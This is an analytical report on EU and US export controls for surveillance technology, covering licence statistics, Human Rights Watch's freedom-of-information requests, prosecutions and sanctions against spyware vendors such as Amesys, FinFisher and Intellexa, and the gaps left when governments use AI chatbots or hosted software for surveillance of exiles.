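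In a March 2024 commentary, SIPRI cited the 67 licence refusals in 2020 and 2021 as evidence that export controls block sales. Member states granted 152 licences in those years, so they refused about three in ten of the applications they decided. By 2024 the refusal rate had fallen to about 4%, with 293 licences granted and 13 refused.

Officials may have become more lenient, or companies may have stopped applying for licences they expected to be refused. The totals fit either explanation. They do not include the reasons for the refusals, some of which may have had more to do with military security than with repression. They also do not show whether one country or several issued the 81 refusals in 2019.

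Phone interception equipment makes up most of the trade in every year for which a breakdown is available. An IMSI catcher has to be near the phone it monitors, so a government that imports one can use it more easily on an exile's relatives than on the exile. Spyware works at any distance, but it accounts for only 7 to 25 licences or applications a year, and some of those may be for exploits or security-testing tools, which the same entry can cover.

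### Why the totals hide who got what

The regulation requires the Commission to report applications for surveillance tools by item, issuing member state and destination, along with the decisions on them. Under non-binding guidelines the Commission issued in January 2024, each government fills in four separate spreadsheets: applications by type of tool, applications by destination, the number of licences granted, and the number refused. The Commission then combines the results for the whole EU.

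The spreadsheets count applications by tool, country and decision separately, which can leave unclear which sales were approved. Suppose a member state receives one application to sell spyware and another to sell an IMSI catcher. One buyer is in Canada and the other in Tajikistan, and officials approve one sale and refuse the other. The spreadsheet entries would fit four different outcomes, including a licence to sell spyware to Tajikistan and a refusal of that same sale. The Commission's list of 71 destinations for 2024 does not show which sales were approved either, because a country is listed if a company applied to sell something there, whether or not officials agreed.

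The guidelines justify the split by saying that a combined table would probably breach exporters' confidentiality or undercut countries that refuse licences. The Commission later told Human Rights Watch that few companies exported such products when it adopted the guidelines, so the data might identify them.

Human Rights Watch rejects this. The regulation calls for tools and countries, not the names of companies or products. The confidentiality clause the Commission relies on covers what governments send to Brussels, and Human Rights Watch argues that it does not limit what the Commission may publish. The organisation also argues that such figures would not count as confidential under EU statistics law.

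Human Rights Watch has the better reading of the regulation, because the text lists item, member state and destination together. Its argument from statistics law is weaker, because that law also protects data that identify a company indirectly. In a country with one well-known vendor, the type of tool and the destination could be enough to identify it. But Bromley and Maletta note that Britain and Switzerland publish their dual-use licences in enough detail to pick out surveillance tools, and that Switzerland does the same for refusals. Both countries still have surveillance companies, so the risk to exporters seems bearable. The worry about undercutting is a better reason to withhold refusals than approvals, because a published refusal might alert a rival seller to a buyer whose purchase was blocked.

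SIPRI was more positive in 2024, suggesting that other countries adopt the EU templates as a minimum standard. The Commission had not yet published a report based on the templates.

### Human Rights Watch's requests to 27 member states

Between November 2024 and February 2026, Human Rights Watch tried to get the spreadsheets through freedom of information requests to licensing authorities in all 27 EU member states and to the European Commission.

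| Response | Authorities |
|---|---|
| Sent data (7) | Bulgaria, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Poland, Sweden |
| Said they had reported no such exports in five years (8) | Austria, Ireland, Latvia, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, and the Belgian regions of Brussels and Flanders |
| Refused or did not answer (12) | Among them France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Spain |

The last group includes some of the EU's largest exporters. Italy has nine spyware makers. Several governments said the data contained trade secrets or could harm national security or foreign relations. Yet the spreadsheets Human Rights Watch obtained held only totals and two-letter country codes.

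The Netherlands refused to release the data, although one of its ministries had already put a version online. The Dutch and Slovenian authorities had asked the Commission how to reply, and their refusals repeated its suggested wording almost exactly. The Commission also refused the request it received. It argued that the data were confidential, related to unfinished decisions, and had been sent through an encrypted system. The last argument is odd, since how someone sends a document has little to do with whether the public may read it.

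The seven datasets still indicated exports to more than two dozen countries with well-documented records of abusive surveillance. Human Rights Watch examined two of these cases closely.

Bulgaria reported the licences it granted, by destination, rather than the applications it received. Between 2020 and 2023 it licensed exports of spyware, phone interception equipment and other surveillance tools to 21 countries, including Azerbaijan, Morocco, Serbia, Uganda, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. In 2022 it approved exports of spyware, phone interception equipment or both to Azerbaijan. By then, researchers had documented Azerbaijani authorities using such tools on journalists and activists.

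Bulgaria's economy minister replied that the country does not allow exports that conflict with its human rights commitments and has "zero tolerance for abuses". The ministry would not discuss the sales to Azerbaijan, citing commercial secrecy.

Human Rights Watch worked out that Poland had approved the export of phone interception equipment to Rwanda, because Poland's applications in 2023 all concerned that one type of tool and it refused none of them. Rwanda has used Pegasus against journalists and dissidents since at least 2017, and its government pursues opponents abroad. The Polish ministry confirmed the licence and said that several agencies had assessed whether Rwanda might use the equipment to violate human rights and had found no such risk. Officials could perhaps have decided that a particular agency was trustworthy enough, but a finding of no risk is hard to reconcile with Rwanda's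 record.

The Commission says that member states are "solely responsible for licensing decisions", as quoted in Human Rights Watch's announcement of the study (2026).

Sweden's licensing authority gave Human Rights Watch only one of the four spreadsheets for each year, citing secrecy. It had given the Commission the same incomplete set. The Swedish company MSAB is a major maker of tools that bypass a phone's lock and copy its contents. Commercial trade records show that MSAB exported such tools to India every year from 2023. The authority said these tools may fall outside the controls because they are not specially designed for covert surveillance. Human Rights Watch found no evidence of misuse of MSAB's products in India.

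Other member states may interpret the rules the same way. Bromley and Maletta counted at least 15 companies in the EU that supply forensic tools, but member states reported only two licences or applications for such tools in 2021 and 2022 combined. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, they reported none in 2024.

### What a licence proves

A licence is good evidence of what officials were willing to allow. When the recipient government's abuses are already on record, the licence also shows that officials either judged the risk acceptable or failed to look into it. Refusals show that officials can block exports under the same system.

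Human Rights Watch treats licences as proof of sales, which goes slightly too far because a licensed deal can still fall through. The Bulgarian and Polish data also do not name the seller, the product or the agency that received it, so they do not show that Azerbaijan or Rwanda used these tools against anyone, let alone an exile. The Polish data are even weaker evidence of use against exiles, because phone interception equipment delivered to Kigali would mostly pick up phones in Rwanda.

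Researchers found Pegasus infections, likely by Azerbaijan, on phones belonging to journalists, activists and a UN worker in Armenia. The two countries were in conflict at the time, and most of this looks like spying on another country's society rather than transnational repression. Pegasus also comes from Israel, so the infections are not evidence of what Bulgaria licensed.

Bulgaria's 21 destinations include none of the ten governments responsible for most of the incidents Freedom House has recorded. That may reflect Bulgarian caution, or only which customers its companies found. The countries that have refused licences could answer this question for their own exports, but they have not published their lists.

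The lack of a licence on record is weak evidence that a government did not buy surveillance technology. The government may have bought from a country that does not publish its licensing decisions, chosen a tool outside the control list, or used a seller who never applied for a licence. Some sellers have been taken to court over unlicensed exports.

### Where the makers are

Bromley and Maletta found 188 companies active in August 2025 that make spyware, forensic tools, phone interception equipment or the systems that police and phone companies use to tap networks. The companies are in 31 countries, and seven of those countries have 65% of the total. About half (51%) are in Europe, 22% in the Americas, 13% in the Middle East and 13% in Asia and Oceania. Africa has one, in South Africa.

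| Country | All companies | Make spyware | Make phone interception equipment | Make forensic tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 35 | 1 | 7 | 16 |
| Israel | 21 | 11 | 7 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 18 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Germany | 15 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Italy | 13 | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| Russia | 11 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| China | 10 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| All 31 countries | 188 | 43 | 48 | 53 |

EU member states have 58 of the companies and 16 of the spyware makers, so most of the market would remain open to buyers even if EU licensing were perfect. The count leaves out makers of face search and social media analysis software.

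Bulgaria, Poland and Greece are not among the 31 countries, although Bulgaria has licensed surveillance tools to 21 destinations. Bromley and Maletta gave each company one location, normally where its main production takes place, and tried to leave out sales offices and subsidiaries. They included only companies whose products they could identify with high certainty. Some makers may be missing, but the gap also suggests that tools are often licensed by a different country from the one where they were developed.

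### How a sale finds an easier licensing office

A corporate group with subsidiaries in several countries can choose where to apply for an export licence. SIPRI calls this "jurisdiction shopping" and says that makers of surveillance tools have shown they can move production from one state to another. Companies can easily move spyware within the EU because such transfers do not normally need a licence.

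Intellexa is the best-traced example of such a group. Predator's developer, Cytrox, began in North Macedonia. In July 2023 the US government blacklisted four of the group's companies, which were in Greece, Ireland, Hungary and North Macedonia. The Greek government has admitted that it licensed Intellexa to export Predator to Madagascar. It is not public whether the group had applied to another authority first, or whether any had refused it. The group had several licensing offices to choose from, but the case does not show that it chose Greece to avoid a stricter one.

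EU governments tell each other which export licences they have refused, and a government considering an essentially identical sale must consult the one that refused it. This safeguard does not help if a company applies first to the most lenient licensing office, because there is no refusal to share. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement also exchange information on refusals, but Israel is not a member.

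NSO's European links are harder to trace. Its affiliate Circles operates in Bulgaria and reportedly sells a product that exploits weaknesses in the phone-signalling system to locate people and intercept their calls. An American private equity firm took control of both companies in 2014. Bulgaria's public register shows that Circles may export until 2028, but Human Rights Watch found no evidence that Circles was behind the sales to Azerbaijan. In 2019 NSO's then owner, Novalpina Capital, said that NSO had export licences from Bulgaria and Cyprus. Both governments denied it, and the Commission's EU-wide totals do not show who was right.

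Resellers create another gap. Licensing officials ask for the end user as well as the purchaser, but they depend heavily on what the applicant tells them. In Israel, one of Bulgaria's 21 destinations, the buyer could be a police force or a related company that will resell the product under Israel's own rules. First Wap's director described a cruder version of this, in which sales went through Jakarta.

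### The EU's evaluation of its rules

The Commission launched its evaluation of the regulation on 25 June 2026, the day it announced the newest figures. It promised to identify shortcomings and draw lessons, according to its announcement, *Report highlights EU's continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026). In July it opened a 12-week public consultation and said it might need to change the rules to meet new security threats and reduce burdens on business, according to MLex's *European Commission seeks feedback on dual-use export controls* (2026).

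Surveys for companies and researchers closed on 11 September, as Malta's cybersecurity centre NCC-MITA had announced, and the public consultation closed on 15 October. Interviews with some affected companies were to follow. The Commission does not appear to have published any findings by early December.

It is unclear how much attention surveillance will get in the European Commission's consultation. Ireland's Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment, in *European Commission public consultation on the EU Dual-Use Regulation*, lists competitiveness, innovation, new technology and administrative burden among the topics, and mentions neither surveillance nor human rights. But the Commission's own consultation page names human rights violations among the harms the regulation addresses.

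The Commission must report its main findings to the European Parliament, the Council and the EU's economic and social committee, as Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs notes in *EU opens targeted consultation to evaluate Dual-Use Regulation*. It does not have to propose a new law, and any new law could take years, since the last revision took ten years.

Human Rights Watch wants governments to report the exporter, end user, destination, value and outcome of every application, with reasons. Naming exporters would go beyond what the regulation now requires. But the Commission could introduce a single table of tools by destination by rewriting its guidelines, without waiting for the regulation to change.

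## Prosecutions, blacklists and sanctions against surveillance vendors

European governments have mostly pursued surveillance vendors through the criminal courts, while the United States has relied on blacklists and sanctions. The European cases have taken years and produced one set of convictions, which the defendants are appealing. The US government could act without a trial, but it has since lifted some of its measures.

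### Amesys and Nexa in France

In 2007 the French company Amesys signed a contract with Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya for a system to intercept and analyse communications. *Amesys and two of its executives*, a case file by the Geneva legal organisation TRIAL International, reports that two human rights groups, FIDH and the French Ligue des droits de l'Homme, filed a criminal complaint in October 2011. A judge opened an investigation in May 2012, although Paris prosecutors had seen too little ground for one.

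In the summer of 2021, fourteen years after the contract, investigating judges charged Amesys, two executives and two employees with complicity in torture. At this stage of French procedure, a charge makes someone a formal suspect but does not send them to trial. In November 2022 the Paris appeal court upheld the charges against the company and the executives but dropped those against the employees. Human Rights Watch reported in May 2026 that the case was still open and that the executives denied the charges.

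No control list named internet monitoring systems in 2007, so Amesys had no specific licensing rule to break, and the charge against it was not based on export law. The complainants could turn to French courts because those courts can try torture committed abroad, but this route is much harder. It requires evidence that Libyan officers used the system to find particular people and then tortured them, and that the company knowingly helped.

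Much of that evidence exists only because the Libyan government fell. One of the six victims who joined the proceedings was arrested and tortured at the end of 2009. According to FIDH's *What are the facts behind the case?*, this suggests that Amesys's system, Eagle, was in use well before the 2011 uprising. In 2015 the judge added files from the security service's archives in Tripoli, which showed officers tracking activists by their email addresses. The defence and the prosecutor both requested further investigative steps, and disputes over these steps later slowed the case again.

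Amesys later became Nexa Technologies. The magazine *Télérama* reported in 2017 that the company had "changed its name and shareholders" to sell to Egypt's new government, according to FIDH's *Surveillance and torture in Egypt and Libya*. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Surveillance and torture in Egypt & Libya* dates the Egyptian sale to 2014 and adds that the judges extended their inquiry to sales to Saudi Arabia. The product, Cerebro, can track a person's electronic communications in real time, given an email address or phone number, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *French technology firm Nexa indicted for complicity in torture and enforced disappearances* (2021).

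The judges charged Nexa's managers in June 2021 and the company that October. In December 2022 the appeal court quashed the charges but let the investigation continue, VOA Africa reported. The government that bought Cerebro is still in power, so investigators have no Egyptian equivalent of the Tripoli archives. That may be one reason the Egyptian case has gone worse for the complainants than the Libyan one.

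### FinFisher and Hacking Team

The German case against FinFisher is the main one built on export law. According to Human Rights Watch, researchers had linked the spyware to governments in Egypt, Bahrain, Turkmenistan and Myanmar by 2013. Gamma International, which sold it at the time, denied that the products were its own. Munich prosecutors concentrated on a single sale to Turkey. Reporters Without Borders and three other organisations filed a complaint in 2019, and investigators searched the company's premises in October 2020. In May 2023 the prosecutors charged four former managers with deliberately exporting spyware without a licence. They allege that the company agreed in January 2015 to supply Turkey's intelligence service for about €5 million, and hid the deal by routing it through a firm in Bulgaria.

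The EU had added spyware systems to its control list in 2014, so the prosecutors had a specific offence to charge. They must show that a listed product left the EU without a licence and that the managers knew, but unlike the French judges, they do not need to trace what the buyer did with it. Eight years still passed between the contract and the charges.

FinFisher was already out of business by then, having filed for insolvency in early 2022 after prosecutors moved to seize its money. A criminal investigation thus closed the company before any court had ruled on the evidence. EDRi's *Predatorgate*, an analysis by a European network of digital rights groups, says the efforts against FinFisher and Hacking Team had not led to the criminal conviction of any executive by the time the Greek court ruled in early 2026.

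The Italian government acted against Hacking Team through export licensing. In July 2015 an intruder published the company's internal files, including its emails and customer records. In spring 2016 Italy's economic development ministry withdrew the general licence that let Hacking Team sell to dozens of countries without seeking approval for each sale. The company could still apply for individual licences. The ministry acted more than two years after the attacks on Ethiopian exiles made the front page of the *Washington Post*, and only after the leak had made the company's customers public.

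EDRi counts both FinFisher and Hacking Team as effectively shut down. This is fair for FinFisher, but a new owner bought Hacking Team in 2019 and turned it into Memento Labs. In October 2025 the security firm Kaspersky traced spyware found in Russia and Belarus to Memento, and Memento's chief executive confirmed that the spyware was the company's.

### The Greek verdict

On 26 February 2026 an Athens court convicted four people over the use of Predator spyware in Greece. Amnesty International's *Convictions in ‘Predatorgate’ scandal offer rare accountability in abuse of surveillance technology* (2026) identifies them as Intellexa founder Tal Dilian, his business partner Sara Hamou, former Intellexa manager Felix Bitzios, and Yiannis Lavranos, whose company allegedly procured the spyware. The court found them guilty of violating the secrecy of communications, gaining unlawful access to information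 systems and interfering with personal data.

The verdict came about five years after the hacking, which took place in 2020 and 2021. The court sentenced each defendant to 126 years and eight months by adding up a penalty for every target. ICIJ's *Greek court convicts Intellexa founder Tal Dilian, three others in wiretapping scandal* (2026) reports 87 targets. The offences were misdemeanours, so each defendant can serve at most eight years, and the court suspended the sentences until the appeal, according to Human Rights Watch's *Greek court finds spyware executives guilty* (2026). John Scott-Railton of the Citizen Lab told ICIJ that no executive of a mercenary spyware company had been convicted and sentenced to prison before.

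The four were convicted over phones hacked in Greece, not over exports. Greece had licensed the sale of Predator to Madagascar, and a company that exports with a licence has not committed an export offence, whatever its customer does later. The company had an office in Greece, and the alleged purchaser did business there. An exile in Berlin hacked by a foreign government would find it far harder to connect a vendor's managers to the attack.

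Nobody has established who ordered the surveillance. The head of Greece's intelligence service, EYP, and a senior aide to the prime minister lost their jobs over the affair, but the government denies political involvement. Maltezou and Souliotis reported for Reuters that in 2024 the Supreme Court's prosecutor shelved the case against EYP and sent only the four private defendants to trial.

Dilian says he will not be a scapegoat. He told the Greek outlet Inside.story that his group sells only to authorised governments, which choose the targets without its knowledge, and he pointed to EYP. In July 2026 the victims' lawyer, Zacharias Kesses, said that Dilian had told an Israeli court he sold the spyware to Greek state bodies (Anadolu Ajansı's *"Intellexa" firmasının, casus yazılım programını Yunanistan devleti mercilerine sattığı iddiası*). Dilian has an interest in shifting the blame, but his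 claim to sell only to governments is hard to reconcile with a case in which everyone convicted is a private individual.

The Athens court referred the file back to prosecutors to look for more serious crimes, including espionage. In November 2026, Supreme Court prosecutor Evangelos Bakelas declined to open new investigations after a complaint by a serving EYP official (Μουστάκα, *Στο αρχείο και πάλι η υπόθεση των υποκλοπών*, *Ta Nea*, 2026). The four defendants' appeal is due to be heard in December. Eight victims have also brought a civil claim (*Greek wiretapping victims sue spyware firm Intellexa for damages*, *The Straits Times*, 2026).

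Spanish courts may be the next to try spyware executives. EDRi reports that three NSO executives have been indicted in one case, and founders and directors of NSO and of Saito Tech, the company behind Candiru, in another. Both cases arose from the hacking of at least 65 people connected with Catalonia.

| Vendor | Sale or conduct | Legal basis | First charge or measure | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
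| Amesys, France | Sale to Libya, 2007 | Complicity in torture | 2021 | Still under investigation in May 2026 |
| Nexa, France | Sale to Egypt, 2014 | Complicity in torture and enforced disappearances | 2021 | Charges quashed in 2022, investigation continuing |
| FinFisher, Germany | Alleged sale to Turkey, 2015 | Export without a licence | 2023 | Company insolvent, no conviction by early 2026 |
| Hacking Team, Italy | Exports to many countries | Power to withdraw a licence | 2016 | Sold and renamed in 2019 |
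| Intellexa, Greece | Hacking in Greece, 2020–2021 | Privacy and hacking offences | Trial verdict in 2026 | Appeal due in December 2026 |

Of the criminal cases in the table, only the FinFisher prosecution rests on an export offence, and none is about spying on exiles, although Hacking Team's and FinFisher's products were both used in attacks on Ethiopians abroad. Prosecution is easier when the victims live in the country that brings the case, or when a fallen government leaves its files behind, but exiles seldom benefit from either condition.

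### What the American measures forbid

The US Commerce Department can put an organisation on its Entity List without proof of a crime if officials believe its activities run against US national security or foreign policy. Bromley and Maletta note that in November 2021 the department added NSO and Candiru, along with Positive Technologies in Russia and a consultancy in Singapore. Techdirt's *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist* (2021) explains that licence applications for the two Israeli firms face a "presumption of denial". The department added four companies in the Intellexa group in July 2023.

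Because a listing applies to a company rather than a product, it can cover hackers for hire, whose work mostly escapes product-based controls. In September 2026 US lawmakers asked the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, to add the Indian firm Appin to the Entity List, according to Techdirt's *entity list* page. A Reuters investigation had described Appin as a leading cyberespionage company. Appin persuaded an Indian court to order the article taken down, but Reuters later got the order reversed.

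The list is less restrictive than its reputation suggests. It does not freeze a listed firm's bank accounts or stop Americans from investing in the firm or buying its products.

Treasury sanctions freeze a target's US assets and bar Americans from doing business with it, and foreign banks tend to avoid it too. In March 2024 the Treasury sanctioned Tal Dilian, Sara Hamou and five companies in the Intellexa group, its first sanctions against a commercial spyware business. It added Felix Bitzios, four other people and another company that September.

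In February 2024 the State Department also introduced a policy that allowed it to refuse visas to people who misuse commercial spyware, help others misuse it or profit from the misuse. It applied the policy to 13 people that April. President Biden's Executive Order 14093, of March 2023, bars federal agencies from using commercial spyware that poses significant security risks to the US government or significant risks of improper use by a foreign government. Agencies can still buy other commercial spyware. The order defines spyware as a complete package that gets into a computer remotely without the user's consent, so it does not cover advertising-data products such as Webloc.

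The EU has no comparable record against vendors. It has banned exports of surveillance tools to certain destinations, and a 2024 directive sets minimum penalties for breaking its sanctions, but Bromley and Maletta credit only the United States with sanctioning spyware makers. Any member state can veto a new EU sanction, and a vote on sanctioning vendors would be awkward for several of them because they hosted Intellexa's companies or licensed its exports.

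### Removals, new owners and new contracts

In the case of Sandvine, a Canadian company that makes equipment for inspecting and managing internet traffic, blacklisting worked as intended. The Commerce Department blacklisted Sandvine in February 2024 for supplying Egypt, saying the country used the technology for mass monitoring and censorship and to target activists. Within months Sandvine had replaced its leadership and promised to stop serving undemocratic governments. It said it had left 32 countries and was leaving another 24. The department removed it from the blacklist in October 2024, and the company has since renamed itself AppLogic Networks.

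Other changes had less to do with reform. At the end of December 2025 the Treasury lifted its sanctions on Hamou and two other people linked to Intellexa. A US official said they had taken steps to separate themselves from the group. The Athens court convicted Hamou two months later. The decisions do not strictly contradict each other, because the court judged what happened in 2020 and 2021, while sanctions are meant to change behaviour. But the Treasury removed pressure on Hamou shortly before a court found there had been good reason for it, and published little explanation.

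NSO has spent years lobbying to come off the Entity List. In October 2025 it confirmed that a group of American investors, reportedly led by the film producer Robert Simonds, had taken a controlling stake. In November David Friedman, ambassador to Israel in President Trump's first term, became executive chairman. The investors could buy NSO while it was still blacklisted because the Entity List restricts supplies to a company, not its ownership. NSO said its operations would stay in Israel under Israeli regulation. The new owners give it better access to Washington and a stronger case for selling to American agencies.

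In September 2024 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) signed a $2 million contract with Paragon, an Israeli competitor of NSO that makes Graphite. The Biden administration suspended the contract within weeks to check that it complied with the 2023 order. An American private equity firm bought Paragon that December. ICE lifted the suspension at the end of August 2025, months after researchers had found Graphite on the phones of journalists in Europe. It could do so without a repeal of the order, which leaves agencies to judge the risks of each product.

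The administration has also suspended a rule that would have made renaming less useful. In September 2025 the Commerce Department extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. It suspended the rule that November as part of a trade truce with China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027. Until the rule applies, officials generally have to list each subsidiary by name. Though aimed at Chinese trade, the suspension incidentally helps spyware groups like Intellexa, which Messieh's *Markets matter* (2024) describes as a complex web of holding companies and vendors.

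### Did blacklisting work?

Bromley and Maletta argue that sanctions let governments target spyware producers swiftly after a case of misuse, and that export controls and sanctions together have yielded significant results. They are right that sanctions are swift compared with the courts, but sanctions are still slow for an exile with an infected phone. NSO's listing came three years after the attack on Omar Abdulaziz, and Intellexa's came two years after the attack on Ayman Nour, while the Amesys case has gone on since 2011 without a trial.

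NSO's finances offer the best evidence that a listing hurts a vendor. By spring 2022 the firm managing the fund that owned most of NSO was calling NSO's shares worthless. That summer the American defence contractor L3Harris dropped talks about buying NSO's technology after the White House objected, and NSO cut about 100 jobs and replaced its chief executive. The listing probably contributed to all of this, but it was not the only cause. NSO was already heavily in debt, the revelations of July 2021 had damaged its reputation, and Apple sued it in the same month as the listing.

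The damage to NSO did not stop customers from using Pegasus. Researchers found that eight Russian- and Belarusian-speaking exiles and journalists had been targeted in the EU, five of them after November 2021. Stelios Kouloglou, a former member of the European Parliament, was also infected twice in that period. A listing can make an American supplier withdraw, but these customers already had the system, and NSO kept supporting it.

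Intellexa kept operating under even tighter restrictions. ICIJ reports that Predator infected the phone of Teixeira Cândido, an Angolan journalist, in May 2024, two months after the first Treasury sanctions and ten months after the Commerce listing. Amnesty International found an attempted Predator attack on a human rights lawyer in Pakistan in summer 2025. ICIJ concludes that the sanctions did not stop the company. These cases prove that, but they do not show whether Intellexa lost customers, paid more for its supplies or sold less than it would have without the sanctions. Nobody outside the group can compare the number of infections before and after the restrictions.

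The opposing view is that blacklisting has mainly rearranged the spyware market. The evidence is good, though some of it comes from cases that involved no blacklist. Amesys became Nexa, Hacking Team became Memento Labs, and Nexa joined Intellexa's sales alliance while French judges were still investigating it. Paragon grew as NSO declined, and marketed itself to democracies as a responsible alternative until its product also appeared on journalists' phones. American investors ended up owning both NSO and Paragon, although NSO's blacklisting was expected to deter them. Buyers can also switch vendors, as Saudi Arabia may have done when NSO cut it off.

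Sandvine and Intellexa received similar treatment in the same months of 2024 but responded in opposite ways. Sandvine sold mostly to ordinary telephone and internet companies and could give up its worst customers to keep the rest, while Intellexa had no ordinary business to protect. Blacklisting appears to work best on companies that need American suppliers, lenders and clients more than they need repressive governments. The vendors most dangerous to exiles are the least likely to be in that position.

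The measures also depend on the government that imposes them. An official can end a sanction with a notice, whereas a conviction stands unless a higher court overturns it. Vendors therefore have reason to wait, lobby and look for American owners, and since 2025 this has started to work. EDRi proposes an outright ban on commercial spyware in the EU, which would bind governments as well as companies. But member states are moving in the opposite direction. Greece has allowed its authorities to use spyware since 2022, and Austria and Ireland are passing laws to do the same.

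## Where AI surveillance falls outside export controls

Licences and blacklists apply to companies that sell surveillance products abroad. Several cases that Anthropic disclosed involved no such sale, because a security officer used a chatbot account or a consultant built the software in the country that wanted it.

For an export control to keep a tool from a government, a control list has to name the tool or a catch-all control has to cover it. Something must also cross a border in the legal sense. The supplier's country has to enforce its rules, and someone has to be able to notice a breach. In shorthand:

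(listed or covered by a catch-all) and exported and enforced and detectable

A tool that fails any condition after the bracket falls outside the controls. A tool that meets every condition may still reach a repressive government, because officials can grant the licence. Israel licenses Pegasus, and governments have still used it on exiles. The table applies the test to four cases. No court or licensing authority has ruled on any of them, so the answers are interpretations.

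| Case | Listed? | Covered by a catch-all? | Exported in law? | Supplier's country enforces? | Could anyone detect a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face search sold by an EU company | No | Possibly | Yes if delivered, disputed if hosted | Yes, but with no known use of the catch-all | Hardly anyone except the seller |
| S2T's platform for profiling social media users | No | Not by the EU's | Unclear | For listed tools | The AI company whose model it used |
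| Chinese security bureau using Claude | No | Doubtful | Not under long-standing US guidance | Yes | The AI company |
| Malian consultant's platform, running on a local model | Only if someone had imported it | No exporter to cover | No | Mali applies neither main list | The AI company, while he used Claude |

### Face search sold from the EU

Suppose an EU company sells a face-search product to the interior ministry of a country that pursues its exiles. The ministry plans to compare videos of marches abroad with its passport photographs. The product is not on any export control list, so any control depends on Article 5, the EU's catch-all for unlisted products designed mainly for covert surveillance.

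Under the Council of the European Union's guidelines, whether Article 5 applies depends largely on how a company packages its product. A complete system that joins cameras to AI or big-data analysis could fall under the definition of cyber-surveillance items, even though the cameras alone do not. A company has a good argument that Article 5 does not apply if it sells a general matching engine that a bank might also buy, but a much weaker one if it sells a version that helps police search crowds. A government could probably use either product to find exiles.

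The technology industry lobbied to narrow the guidelines while the Commission was drafting them. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2023) wanted the Commission to remove references to misuse, which it thought contradicted the "specially designed" test. It also wanted the guidelines to state explicitly that the definition excludes facial detection, which finds a face in a picture without identifying anyone. The association had a point about design, since a product's misuse does not show what its makers intended. But Article 5 also covers the buyer's intentions, and past misuse is good evidence of those. The final guidelines kept reports of misuse among the warning signs.

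Breaches would be very hard to detect. A company that thinks its product is uncontrolled does not apply for a licence, so officials have no record of the sale. Exiles also rarely learn that a ministry has used face search on them.

The US proposal of July 2024, which the Commerce Department had still not adopted by September 2025, is more direct. According to SIPRI, it would require licences for some exports of face recognition systems "specially designed for mass-surveillance and crowd scanning". That wording excludes phone locks and passport gates, which caused much of the trouble in Europe. It might also exclude software that searches for one face at a time, even though an officer needs nothing more to identify a marcher in a photograph.

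The same proposal would have required a licence to send any listed item to "foreign security end users", meaning police and security services, in countries under a US arms embargo or on the US terrorism list. Officials would not have had to show that a particular police force planned any abuse. The requirement would have covered China, Russia and Iran, but not Turkey and Egypt, which rank second and fifth in Freedom House's count of incidents.

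### Software that stays on the seller's server

The company could also offer the face search software as a service, keeping it on a server and letting the ministry log in without ever receiving a copy. SIPRI explained in February 2025 that up to four steps in such a deal might count as an export. The provider uploads the software to a server, which may belong to a separate cloud company. It then gives the customer access. The cloud company may also get access for maintenance. The customer then downloads the results.

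Governments disagree about which of these steps need a licence, even when a control list names the software.

| Country | What decides whether there is an export | Result if the server is in the EU and the ministry is outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | The server's location for the upload, and possibly the customer's for access | No licence for the upload, perhaps one for giving access |
| Netherlands and UK | The location of whoever uses the software | Probably an export |
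| United States | Not an export by itself if strong encryption keeps the cloud company out | Usually no licence |

The last column applies each country's rule to the example. The American exemption does not apply if the customer is on the Entity List or the server is in a country under an arms embargo. SIPRI criticises the reliance on encryption because it may draw attention away from who the customer is and what they want. That criticism seems right for surveillance, because encryption protects the software from theft but does not stop a ministry that pursues exiles from logging in as a customer.

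Germany and the Netherlands apply the same EU regulation differently, which also gives a corporate group a reason to prefer one country over another. Nobody knows how many vendors sell surveillance tools as hosted software. Bromley and Brockmann want governments to review their policies on hosted software and share information about cases where vendors use it to supply intrusion tools.

The United States has been the most permissive. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department held that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that companies have relied widely on these opinions, which are still on the department's website.

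A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would change this by letting the department require a licence when foreign entities use controlled items through a cloud network (Bloomberg Government, *BGOV Bill Analysis*, 2026). The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 (The Lobby, *Remote Access Security Act*). In August it was still with the Senate Banking Committee (Policy Soup, *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood*), and it will lapse if it has not passed both houses when this Congress ends in January 2027.

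The bill would do little to protect exiles because it extends existing controls to remote use, and most of the AI tools in the disclosed cases are not subject to any export controls. Its supporters were mainly worried about Chinese companies renting advanced AI chips in foreign data centres.

### The S2T platform and public posts

S2T's platform sorted people's social media posts by the writer's location and politics. Control lists exclude such tools because they count as open surveillance, on the reasoning that people knowingly expose what they post publicly. That is true of each post on its own, but people may not expect how their posts will be combined. An Iranian who complains about prices on X can expect strangers to read the complaint, but probably not that a vendor will combine it with 200 others to label the writer a diaspora opponent of the regime. An authority could argue that this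 hidden purpose makes the surveillance covert and brings such a platform under Article 5. No authority is known to have tried, and the article would apply to S2T only if it exported from the EU.

S2T appears to be Israeli and Singaporean. Both countries apply one of the main control lists, but neither has to apply the EU's catch-all or its human rights criteria. It is also unclear what S2T exported. Forbidden Stories found its brochure in leaked files from the Colombian military, which suggests the company was offering a product to governments well beyond the Gulf. But the platform Anthropic found also produced finished briefings. If a Gulf customer receives only a briefing, no surveillance software has left Israel or Singapore, just as a hacker for hire can send stolen emails without exporting a hacking tool.

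Exporting the hacking system advertised in the brochure might require a licence, because systems that deliver spyware are listed items. Export controls could therefore apply to the hacking but not to the profiling used to choose its targets.

### A security bureau with a chatbot account

The Chinese state security bureau that used Claude for its briefings on dissidents abroad presumably reached it through a VPN, which makes a connection seem to come from somewhere else.

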